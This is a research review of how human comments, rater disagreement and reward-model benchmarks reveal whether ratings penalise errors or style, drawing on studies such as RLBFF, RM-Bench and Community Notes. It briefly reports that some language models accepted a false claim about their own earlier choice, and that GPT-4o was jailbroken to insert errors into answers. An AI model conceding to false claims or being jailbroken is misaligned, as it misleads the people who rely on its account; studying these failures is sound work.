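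The effect on a language model trained with the reward model was larger. Four LLM judges preferred its answers 52% of the time and preferred answers from a model trained without the bonus 39% of the time. The preferred model's answers were also shorter.

The reward model's critiques also used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often than those of the version without the bonus, and "clear" and "comprehensive" less often. This is what one would expect if the model had moved from praising presentation to finding errors, but word counts can't show whether the answers it called incorrect were actually wrong.

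#### Why the label hides the reason

Wang and colleagues also explain why a preference label leaves so much open. They imagine that each answer has a list of qualities **z**, such as accuracy and politeness, and that each comparison has a list of weights **w** for how much those qualities matter there. An ordinary reward model compresses all of this into one number:

$$r(x,y) \approx \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_K z_K$$

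How much we can learn about a rater's weights from a label depends on which two replies were compared. In the boiling-water example, the false but clear reply scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, and the true but tangled reply scores 1 and 0. If a careful rater prefers the tangled reply, accuracy must have had the larger weight. But a true, clear reply should beat a false, tangled one whatever the weights are, so we learn nothing about them from that label. A critique is most useful in this second case, because only the rater can say which fault mattered.

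Wang and colleagues argue that training on critiques teaches the model to rely on the real reasons for each preference instead of on features that winning answers merely tend to share. This works only if the critiques contain those reasons. If annotators justify their choices after the fact, the model gets its bonus for reproducing the justifications.

### Turning comments into yes-or-no criteria

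Binary Flexible Feedback, the method in NVIDIA's *RLBFF*, relies less on comments being honest accounts of a choice. It uses them to label individual qualities of a single answer. Wang and colleagues found no existing dataset with such labels, so they made one from HelpSteer3, which contains 40,821 prompts with two answers each. Each answer has comments of 50 to 250 words from up to three people.

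Suppose an annotator wrote this about the tangled reply: "The response is slightly helpful. It's right that water boils at a lower temperature, but I had to read the sentence three times." The method would process the comment as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the criteria that the comment applies to the answer. For each one, it copies the supporting words and marks the criterion yes, no or partially. Here it might produce "accuracy: yes", citing "It's right that water boils at a lower temperature", and "clarity: no", citing "I had to read the sentence three times".
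2. Software compares the copied words with the comment and discards the criterion if they don't roughly match. This removed 2.2% of the criteria. In early trials without the requirement to cite words, the model had often invented criteria.
3. The researchers discard "helpfulness", because it is a verdict on the whole answer. They also discard everything marked "partially", which was 13.8% of the criteria, because people mean different things by it.
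4. An embedding model compares the meanings of the remaining criteria. A criterion survives only if each of the other annotators of that answer mentioned a similar one, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (identical meanings would score 1). "Accuracy" can then match "correctness".

The last step cut the data from about 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, or 33,000 if matching criteria from three annotators count as one. Wang and colleagues chose to lose many good labels to keep out bad ones. A looser threshold of 0.7 kept nearly three times as much data but produced a worse reward model.

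The surviving criteria have 1,414 different names, in which the most common words are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". The data therefore labels accuracy and clarity separately, which a single rating does not. It also includes praise as well as faults, so an accurate but unclear answer can be explicitly marked as accurate.

Three volunteers each checked 126 of the extracted criteria against the original comments. The majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases. The volunteers agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.447 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek-V3 extracted the criteria correctly from the comments. The volunteers didn't check whether the answer was unclear, or whether unclarity had lowered its rating.

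### One answer, one question

The reward model learns from these labels to judge an answer *y* to a prompt *x* on any criterion *c* that someone names. Its input is the conversation followed by an instruction to say only whether the answer satisfies the criterion, Yes or No. The score is the difference between the log probabilities of the two words:

$$r(x,y,c) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,c) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x,y,c)$$

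A score of 0 means that the model gives Yes and No equal probability. If it gives Yes a probability of 90% and No 10%, the score is log 9, or about 2.2. Reversing the probabilities gives −2.2. The formula is much like the earlier one for bare ratings, except that the model now predicts the answer to a specific question instead of general approval.

Wang and colleagues test their models with criteria such as "accuracy of facts" and "clarity of expression". A user could also write a criterion for tone. A model that was right about everything with 90% confidence would score the boiling-water replies like this:

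| Reply | Accuracy of facts | Clarity of expression | Respectful tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False ("No. Water boils at 212 °F wherever you are.") | −2.2 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| True but tangled | +2.2 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| True but condescending | +2.2 | +2.2 | −2.2 |

Each reply has a different pattern of scores, which indicates how to repair it. These are ideal scores, however. A real reward model reads the whole reply whichever criterion it receives, so tangled syntax could still lower the reply's accuracy score.

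The method also avoids combining the scores using weights that somebody has to choose. Wang and colleagues trained a language model using a slower version of the reward model that reasons before answering. Each training example had one criterion attached. The language model wrote several answers without access to the criterion, and the reward model scored them on that criterion alone.

But this doesn't really remove the weights. If clarity is the criterion in twice as many examples as accuracy, it gets twice as many chances to influence the language model. When the criterion is clarity, the false reply earns a high reward for being easy to read, with no penalty for the error. Other examples, whose criterion is accuracy, have to correct this.

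Someone also has to choose which criteria to ask about. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba argue that naming criteria in advance works for tasks with clear rules but not for open-ended conversation, where the important qualities vary from case to case. Developers could ask about many criteria at once, since each question takes the faster version less than a tenth of a second. They would then have a list of an answer's faults but wouldn't know which one led a rater to reject it.

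### Explaining a choice nobody made

All the methods that use human comments depend on people being able to explain their judgments accurately. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, citing differences between the stockings instead.

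In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the reasons people give for their choices in a task like the ones that produce RLHF data. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better answer in each pair. On some trials, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a justification. But on four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice.

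Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected.

In one trial, a participant was asked why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly stated that Lucifer *is* a planet and one of the brightest objects in the night sky. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". The participant had just rejected this answer but now described its error as a strength, which suggests that written reasons may be a poor way to learn about factual errors.

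The 91% figure is easy to misread, though. It doesn't mean that 91% of the reasons were made up. Wu had language models compare each explanation with both answers, then checked the results by hand:

| What the explanation referred to | Number of trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected answer shown on the page | 42 | 21% |
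| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 explanations drawn from the rejected answer are the clearest failures, because a feature found only in the rejected answer can't have been a reason for choosing the other one. But 62% of the 111 unchallenged explanations with identifiable content referred to the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though the rejected one was on the screen, so people evidently remembered something about what they had liked.

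Some participants may also have noticed the swap without saying so. Nine who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. An explanation counted as an objection only if it explicitly said that the wrong answer was on the page, so criticizing that answer wasn't enough.

The design made swaps hard to catch because the page showed one answer without its original label, whereas annotation software often keeps both answers on the screen. Many preferences were also probably weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. Someone who barely prefers one answer may easily accept the other. Participants also gave reasons for choosing an answer, and people might be better at remembering what annoyed them about one they rejected.

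The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for a preference they don't have, but not how often they do so when nobody has swapped the answers. Even the explanations that drew on the original choice don't prove what caused it, because a participant could have chosen quickly on a general impression and remembered a convenient detail later.

Replacing people with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu had fifteen models choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had picked the other one. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim when their original reasoning was still in the conversation. But when they had given only a choice, some accepted the claim much more often. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time with its reasoning present and 51.7% without it. A model that explains someone else's preference, as in the method of Just and colleagues,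 is in a similar position because it is given a choice and has to find reasons that fit.

### When a description is enough

A written reason can misstate why someone rejected an answer and still identify a real flaw in it. Suppose someone gives the tangled reply a thumbs-down because they were hoping for "No". When asked to explain, they reread it and complain that it is hard to follow. That wasn't why they rejected the reply, but the complaint is true, and a developer who acts on it will improve the reply.

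This makes the choice-blindness results less damaging to Binary Flexible Feedback than to methods that treat a comment as the explanation of a preference. To learn what "clarity: no" means, a reward model needs examples of unclear answers, whether or not they were rejected for being unclear. False descriptions are still a problem, as when the participant called the claim about Lucifer accurate.

Developers need to know why people reject answers when deciding how much weight to give each fault. If people mention unclarity in half their complaints because it is easy to describe, but mostly reject answers for being wrong, a company that counts comments will spend too much on making answers clearer.

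Evidence from real ratings suggests that this risk depends on what people write about. Chen and colleagues found that the reasons people gave for their choices in the PRISM dataset were more closely related to how they perceived the answers than to text features that software could measure. A comment such as "I chose it because it was factual" is therefore evidence that the answer seemed factual to that person, who might have written the same about a false answer that was stated confidently.

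More concrete comments did predict behaviour. People who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length when they rated answers, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. This was true even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, so they can't just have been describing the answers they were rating. Their general priorities, such as how much they valued accuracy compared with creativity, didn't predict the weight they gave to length. A comment like "too long" may therefore be a better guide to the cause of a rating than "not helpful". Complaints about a particular sentence might be as good a guide, but the study tested only requests about length.

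### Does agreement between annotators help?

If three annotators separately describe a reply as unclear, it is probably unclear to many readers, and the label is unlikely to come from one person's carelessness or odd taste. But all three may still be wrong about why they rejected the reply, because people tend to share the same theories about their own behaviour.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of choice in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. Fifty people made 750 choices between imaginary emails, picking the one they would rather have an AI draft. They mentioned urgency most often as a reason, and 66% brought it up when looking back at the end, but overall they chose urgent emails no more often than others. The effort needed to write an email predicted the choices much better, with a correlation of 0.60, but only 32% mentioned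 it at the end.

A rule that kept only widely shared reasons would have kept urgency here. Predictions that weighted each factor by the importance people assigned to it were right 57.7% of the time. Equal weights were right 58.9% of the time, and weights taken from people's choices were right 61.3% of the time.

The mismatch is less complete than Lai and colleagues suggest. Participants ranked urgency only slightly above effort (average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18), and the study used only 16 different emails. Participants also seemed more willing to hand over urgent routine emails than urgent unusual ones, so urgency could have influenced many choices in opposite directions and still had no effect on average.

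Requiring annotators to agree on a fault can also make unclarity look like the main problem if it is easier to notice than error. Suppose each of three annotators has a 30% chance of noticing a factual error and an 80% chance of noticing a tangled sentence, independently of the others. All three will mention the error 2.7% of the time (0.3³) and the tangled sentence 51.2% of the time (0.8³). If the two faults were equally common, about 19 complaints of unclarity would remain for every complaint of error.

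In Binary Flexible Feedback, the outcome could be different but no better. An annotator who misses the error may write that the answer is accurate. The rule that Wang and colleagues describe compares the names of criteria, so "accuracy: yes" from two annotators could match "accuracy: no" from the third, even though they disagree about whether the answer was accurate. Requiring the yes-or-no answers to match as well would remove the conflict, but it would also remove the complaint of the one annotator who spotted the error.

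It would therefore make more sense to check a lone complaint about a factual error against a source than to discard it because nobody else made it. For a complaint about wording, developers could use the one-fault edits described earlier. If someone calls the tangled reply hard to follow but also rejects the clear version, "Yes, water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude", the tangled wording can't have been the only reason.

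## What does disagreement between raters say about the cause?

Disagreement between raters is weak evidence about the cause of a bad rating. In theory, raters should agree about plain errors and disagree about matters of taste, such as length, layout and tone. A unanimous rejection would then suggest an error, and a split vote would suggest a problem with style.

Real ratings only partly support this. Raters often disagree about style, but they also disagree about errors, because some notice them and others don't.

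### What raters divide over

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and rated the better one as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer separately, and the paper treats the higher-scored answer as the preferred one. The paper calls a pair divided if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had a strong preference.

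Annotators disagreed on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The HelpSteer2 figure includes samples that were excluded from the original release because annotators disagreed too much, so a reward model trained on that release doesn't learn from them.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed with one another moderately well (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). One pair can have several causes. These were the main ones:

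| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in what people want rather than careless rating. That seems right, but errors played a part in about one in seven of the pairs raters disagreed on in MultiPref, and almost one in four in HelpSteer2.

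The list has no category for unclarity, though complexity comes closest. One example is an explanation of Schrödinger's cat that mentions the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which a physics student may find clear but most other people won't. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, so, as with the downvoted review comments, these may not be the raters' real reasons.

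A bigger problem for the hypothesis is that the percentages cover only divided pairs. If errors were also involved in 14% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators agreed on, a split vote would give no evidence about whether an error was involved, whereas if the figure were 40%, a split vote would be decent evidence against an error. Testing the hypothesis would require labelling the agreed pairs too.

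Suppose raters disagree only somewhat more often about style than about errors. Suppose also that half of all rejected answers contain an error, the other half have a style fault, and two raters disagree about 40% of the errors and 60% of the style faults. A disagreement then raises the chance of a style fault from 50% to 60%, and agreement raises the chance of an error by the same amount. A single rating leaves both chances at 50%, because there is no second rating to compare it with.

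### Why errors divide raters

Raters can disagree about errors even though scores for correctness closely followed scores for helpfulness in HelpSteer2. That correlation mostly reflects what one person thinks of an answer, so it doesn't show that different people would agree. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors can be hard to detect and that people differ in how much they mind the ones they find.

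In one example, a user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo *n*, and an answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Someone who has studied number theory will probably reject this at once, while someone who hasn't may find it convincing.

Imagine that four raters choose between the false but readable reply about boiling water and the true but tangled one. Anyone who notices the error picks the true reply, and anyone who misses it picks the false one. If raters notice the error independently of one another, the results are:

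| Chance that a rater notices the error | All four pick the true reply | The raters divide | All four pick the false reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 19% | under 1% |
| 50% | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| 5% | under 1% | 19% | 81% |

Raters agree as often when almost none of them notice an error as when almost all of them do, but when almost none notice it, they agree on the wrong reply. Unanimous approval is therefore poor evidence that an answer is true when an error in it would be hard to spot.

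The middle row would look the same if the two replies differed only in length and half of all people preferred long replies. Four raters would again split 88% of the time, so we can't tell from the votes whether the raters differ in knowledge or in taste. Showing them a reliable source, as suggested earlier, could help us tell, because only people who had missed an error would have a reason to change their votes.

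### How standard reward models treat divided pairs

Before training, developers often replace the raters' votes with the majority's choice, which discards the evidence from disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both on majority labels and on every rater's label, then tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset. A good reward model should give two answers very different scores when people agree about which is better, and similar scores when they disagree.

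The models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators were divided as when they agreed on a favourite. For one model, trained to predict average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points on pairs with a clear favourite and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, much closer to the clear-favourite figure. Across all divided pairs it was 1.22, about halfway between the figures for clear favourites and ties, so the model's scores partly reflected disagreement.

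Zhang and colleagues found similar results when they trained reward models on every label, even though two votes each way push a Bradley-Terry model towards equal scores. A reward model has to predict from the text of new answers, and it may not learn which texts divide people unless its training rewards this.

If three of four raters miss a hidden error and prefer the false answer, a language model may learn to produce such answers almost as strongly as if all four had checked the facts and approved.

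### Predicting a range of opinions

A single score per answer also can't distinguish a pair of answers that everybody finds equally good from a pair where half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. In both cases, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero. Distributional reward models address this by predicting a range of scores for each answer.

In one version, Zhang and colleagues assume that different people's scores for answer A follow a bell curve with mean *m*_A and standard deviation *s*_A. A large standard deviation means that people disagree about the answer. The difference between a person's scores for two answers then also follows a bell curve:

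$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(m_A - m_B,\; s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers alike. During training, ρ depends on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 points in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and 1.5 or more as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences are close to those in the annotators' labels.

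Suppose two answers, A and B, have equal means and no correlation. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will significantly prefer either answer. If both are 1, it predicts that only 28% will call it a tie, while 14% will significantly prefer A and another 14% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

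A second version predicts the chance that an annotator will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive the answer is by multiplying the chance of a 1 by the chance of a 5. The product is 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance of each, and zero for an answer that everyone gives a 3.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the models detected strongly divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

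| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Chance of each score | – | 0.648 |

For the Bradley-Terry models, a small gap between two answers' scores was used as the sign that annotators disagreed, and it did slightly worse than guessing. This may be partly because the gap is also small when people agree that two answers are equally good. The best distributional models improved on the best Bradley-Terry ones by about 0.16 on each dataset, and they picked the answer that annotators preferred about as often as the ordinary models did.

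A score of 0.648 still means that the model ranks a divided pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time. The model also doesn't identify what people disagree about. When Zhang and colleagues used such a model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, 42% involved a choice between answering and refusing, and 16% were ambiguous requests. Developers would still have to read the answers to see whether one contained an error.

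### Measuring the spread with yes-or-no ratings

Preference pairs alone don't determine how far opinions about an answer spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove this for models that predict a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s* for each answer. Their formula for the chance that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

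where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. As with Bradley-Terry scores, adding the same number to every mean changes nothing. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number also changes nothing, because it cancels out.

For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 imply that 76% of people prefer A. So do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. A developer who sees a large predicted standard deviation therefore can't tell whether people disagree a lot or the model uses large numbers.

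The labels Zhang and colleagues used probably solve the second problem, because with fixed cut-offs for ties and slight preferences, multiplying everything by ten would make ties much rarer. But they don't determine the overall level, since they still concern only differences.

Fang and colleagues fix both the level and the scale by adding two yes-or-no ratings of each answer, such as "Is it at least acceptable?" and "Is it good?". These ask whether the answer's value to a person exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher one τ₂. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares of people who say yes, then *z*₁ = Φ⁻¹(*q*₁) and *z*₂ = Φ⁻¹(*q*₂) are the corresponding positions on the bell curve, and

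$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad m = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

There are two equations and two unknowns, so the solution is unique. If the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84% of people call a reply acceptable and 16% call it good, then *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is −1, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% call another reply acceptable and 31% call it good, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2. People like the two replies equally on average, but they disagree twice as much about the second.

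A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has only one threshold, so the approval rate can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation. With the threshold at 0, an approval rate of 69% fits a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, or a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Adding a middle option would supply a second threshold, as long as people used the options consistently.

Fang and colleagues report that both reward models and trained language models improved on four datasets with divided ratings. However, the yes-or-no labels came from other reward models and LLM judges, because existing datasets rarely contain such labels from people. Machine labels can set the scale, but they don't directly measure how much people disagree about an answer.

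The proof also assumes a bell curve, which may poorly describe a hidden error. If half the raters notice that a reply is false and the other half don't, their scores will probably form a low cluster and a high one, with few in between. The model that predicts the chance of each score from 1 to 5 can represent two clusters. But two clusters wouldn't prove that the reply was false, because they could also form if half the raters loved its jokes and the other half hated them.

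### When the losing answer is also right

A majority vote can also make a defensible answer look wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Someone from Sabah who prefers "1963" isn't making a mistake, but when the majority votes for "1957", that preference looks the same as a vote for a false answer.

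Chua and colleagues argue that a single reward target can't distinguish between a losing answer that is invalid and one that is valid from another point of view. To see how common the problem is, they had 20 Malaysians judge AI answers to 107 prompts on topics such as culture and religion. Three people marked each of the three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, but picking a single winner would keep only one.

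Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted that share at random, at least two answers would have won a majority on about 80% of the prompts, close to the 79% observed. The 79% is therefore evidence that participants were generous, but not that different groups had different good reasons for their judgments. It also counts only answers with majority support, so it doesn't measure how often a minority is right.

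The comparison with picking a winner also slightly misrepresents reward models, which score every answer and can give two good ones similar scores. But the argument doesn't depend on the percentages, and it also applies to a lone rater who spots an error.

### Accuracy tags on Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses both separate fault labels and disagreement. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons for their rating. X displays a note publicly if enough volunteers with different points of view rate it helpful.

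The tags distinguish three faults that a rating alone does not. *Supernotes* (2024) lists "Incorrect information" for errors, "Typos or unclear language" for unclarity and "Argumentative or biased language" for tone. Other tags cover bad sources, missing points and notes the post didn't need.

#### Separating viewpoint from quality

The basic scoring formula predicts how rater *r* will rate note *n*:

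$$\text{rating}_{rn} \approx g + l_r + h_n + v_r v_n$$

Here *g* is the average rating, *l_r* is how lenient the rater is, and *h_n* is how helpful the note is. *v_r* represents the rater's viewpoint and *v_n* the note's, and their product is positive when the two match. The system estimates all of these from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics.

Suppose raters have viewpoints of −1 or +1, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and *g* and *l_r* are zero. If everyone on one side rates a note helpful and no one on the other does, *h_n* is 0.5 and *v_n* is 0.5 or −0.5. If half the people on each side rate it helpful, *h_n* is still 0.5 but *v_n* is zero. Both notes have an even split of ratings, so an ordinary average would be the same for both, even though only the first note's ratings split by viewpoint.

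The formula doesn't explain the second split, which might come from an error that half the raters noticed. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model also gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. A rater who checks every source therefore has no more influence than one who checks none.

#### Complaints from unexpected people

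The Community Notes documentation (2025) describes a special rule for the "Incorrect" tag. The system estimates how likely each rater is to use the tag on a given note, based partly on the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If the tag is "surprisingly popular" among people who seemed unlikely to use it, the note needs a higher score before X will display it. If the signal is strong enough, the system can block the note entirely.

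The strength of an accuracy complaint as evidence that a note is false depends a lot on who makes it. Suppose, for illustration, that opponents of a note's viewpoint call it incorrect 40% of the time when it is true and 50% of the time when it is false, while supporters call it incorrect 2% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. One complaint from an opponent then multiplies the odds that the note is false by only 1.25, while one from a supporter multiplies them by 10.

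A rule added in February 2025 rejects notes that raters with opposing viewpoints agree are unhelpful. It applies if at least three raters on each side have rated the note, its average helpfulness is at most 0.4 on each side, and the mean of the two averages is at most 0.3. A note with averages of 0 and 0.6 has the same mean as one with 0.2 and 0.4, but the rule rejects only the second, because both sides rated it low.

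Agreement between political opponents makes partisanship a less likely explanation for an "Incorrect" tag, but people on both sides might still find a true note confusing and mark it down for accuracy, as Wu and Aji's experts did with ungrammatical answers.

#### What people tick

Community Notes publishes its notes and ratings every day, so anyone can study how people use the tags. The most common complaint is "note not needed", which concerns none of the three faults. In R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of 35.5 million ratings from September 2025 to March 2026, this tag appeared on 42.4% of the "not helpful" ratings of human-written notes and 50.6% of those of AI-written notes. Many of the rejected AI notes were accurate but beside the point, such as one that correctly identified the origin of a meme character when the post was only a joke.

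The "not needed" tag may describe the post more than the note. Community Notes acknowledges this in its documentation, so one of its models also uses the ratings of other notes on the same post. If all the notes have the tag, raters probably think the post doesn't need correcting, however good the note is. A chatbot company could similarly check whether every answer to a certain kind of question gets a thumbs-down.

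Some raters give no reason. Birdwatch Archive displays one "not helpful" rating, from September 2025, with none of the reasons ticked. A single record can't show how common this is, but an unticked "Incorrect" box is weak evidence that a note is accurate.

The tags may also miss errors that are hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compared the reasons raters gave with how hard the claims were to verify. On harder claims, raters complained slightly more often that a note missed key points, but no more often that it was incorrect. The paper's explanation is that the evidence on such claims tends to be incomplete. It may also be that raters who can't check a claim avoid calling a note incorrect and choose a vaguer complaint. The data can't separate the two explanations, because it doesn't show how many of the notes were incorrect.

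A model trained on the tags predicts rejection much better than the reasons for it. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on notes attached to 104,966 posts. The best model for English had an F1 score of 0.92 for predicting whether a note was helpful, but no model reached 0.70 for predicting the reasons. Some gap is unsurprising, because choosing among 18 reasons is harder than choosing between two verdicts. Xing and colleagues also blame the tags, which have no official definitions, so one rater's "missing key points" may be another's "incorrect".

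#### Could a chatbot use the same method?

Comparing viewpoints takes many ratings. The R Street Institute analysis counted 908 ratings of human-written notes for every human-written note that X displayed. Even so, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, found that 87.7% of the notes from the first four years never got beyond "Needs More Ratings".

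Most chatbot answers have only one reader, so there is no second rating to compare. Developers could show a sample of answers to several people, but they would have to decide which differences between raters matter. Political views would matter for an answer about immigration, but probably not for one about boiling water, where knowledge of physics matters more.

The idea of an unexpected complaint could still apply to a single reader if that person's earlier ratings were available. Someone who dislikes most long answers reveals little by disliking another one. But if someone who nearly always approves of long, confident answers gives one a thumbs-down, its style is a less likely cause, and the answer is worth fact-checking.

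## Do trained reward models penalise errors or style?

Trained reward models penalise both errors and style. Most score a true answer above a false one when the two look alike, but many score the false answer higher if it is longer or has more headings and bullet points. They do much better when developers instruct them to score accuracy. These results concern length and formatting, and there is far less evidence about unclear writing.

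### Crossing correctness with style

The best-known test is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which has a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts on chat, maths, coding and safety. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make it add factual errors. People checked both versions. For maths and coding, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to each prompt and kept one correct and one incorrect answer.

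GPT-4o then rewrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons:

| Correct answer | Incorrect answer: concise | Incorrect answer: detailed | Incorrect answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
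| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the easy pairs, the correct answer also has the more elaborate style, so a reward model can succeed by rewarding length and formatting. In the hard pairs, doing so leads it to the wrong answer. Guessing scores 50%, and a reward model that scores content should do well on all three settings, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains.

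In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

The reward model with the best average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of normal pairs and 46.6% of hard pairs.

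Some of the failures on hard pairs may be defensible. The concise correct answers to chat prompts average 40 tokens, while the incorrect answers with Markdown average 489, and people may prefer the longer answer despite its mistake, as Arena noted. This defence is weaker in maths, where good layout does little to make a wrong solution useful. Even so, Skywork's model chose correctly on only 28.4% of hard maths pairs.

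A high score on hard pairs doesn't by itself show that a model penalises errors rather than style, either. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard pairs, far above Skywork's model, but only 57.5% on easy ones. It seems to have had the opposite bias, towards short, plain answers.

### What a named criterion changes

In 2025, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used RM-Bench to compare an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with their criterion-based one, which they trained on yes-or-no judgments extracted from people's comments. Both started from the same language model and used the same prompts and answers, but with different labels.

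| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.2% | 82.0% | 64.2% |
| Trained only on "helpfulness" | 85.3% | 82.3% | 72.2% |
| Given a named criterion | 85.5% | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Given a named criterion, reasons first | 88.9% | 86.4% | 83.4% |

The Bradley-Terry model's accuracy falls by 25 points from easy to hard pairs, and the criterion-based model's by only 5.

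A rough calculation separates the influence of correctness from that of style. Suppose the log odds of choosing the right answer are *c* + *s* in easy pairs and *c* − *s* in hard ones, where *c* is the effect of correctness and *s* is the effect of style. For the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds are 2.11 and 0.58, so *c* is 1.35 and *s* is 0.76. For the criterion-based model, they are 1.77 and 1.42, so *c* is 1.60 and *s* is 0.18. Style therefore has 57% as much influence as correctness in the first model and 11% as much in the second. The calculation predicts 79% and 83% accuracy on normal pairs, slightly less than the models achieved, so the assumption is only approximately right.

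*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing methods for removing style bias raised scores on RM-Bench's hard pairs but consistently lowered them on easy ones. The paper treats the lower scores as a drawback and proposes changing particular neurons in the reward model instead. But a successful correction should lower scores on easy pairs somewhat. If the Bradley-Terry model above kept its *c* of 1.35 but stopped rewarding style, it would score about 79% in every setting, ten points lower than before on easy pairs. The drop is worrying only if accuracy on normal pairs falls too.

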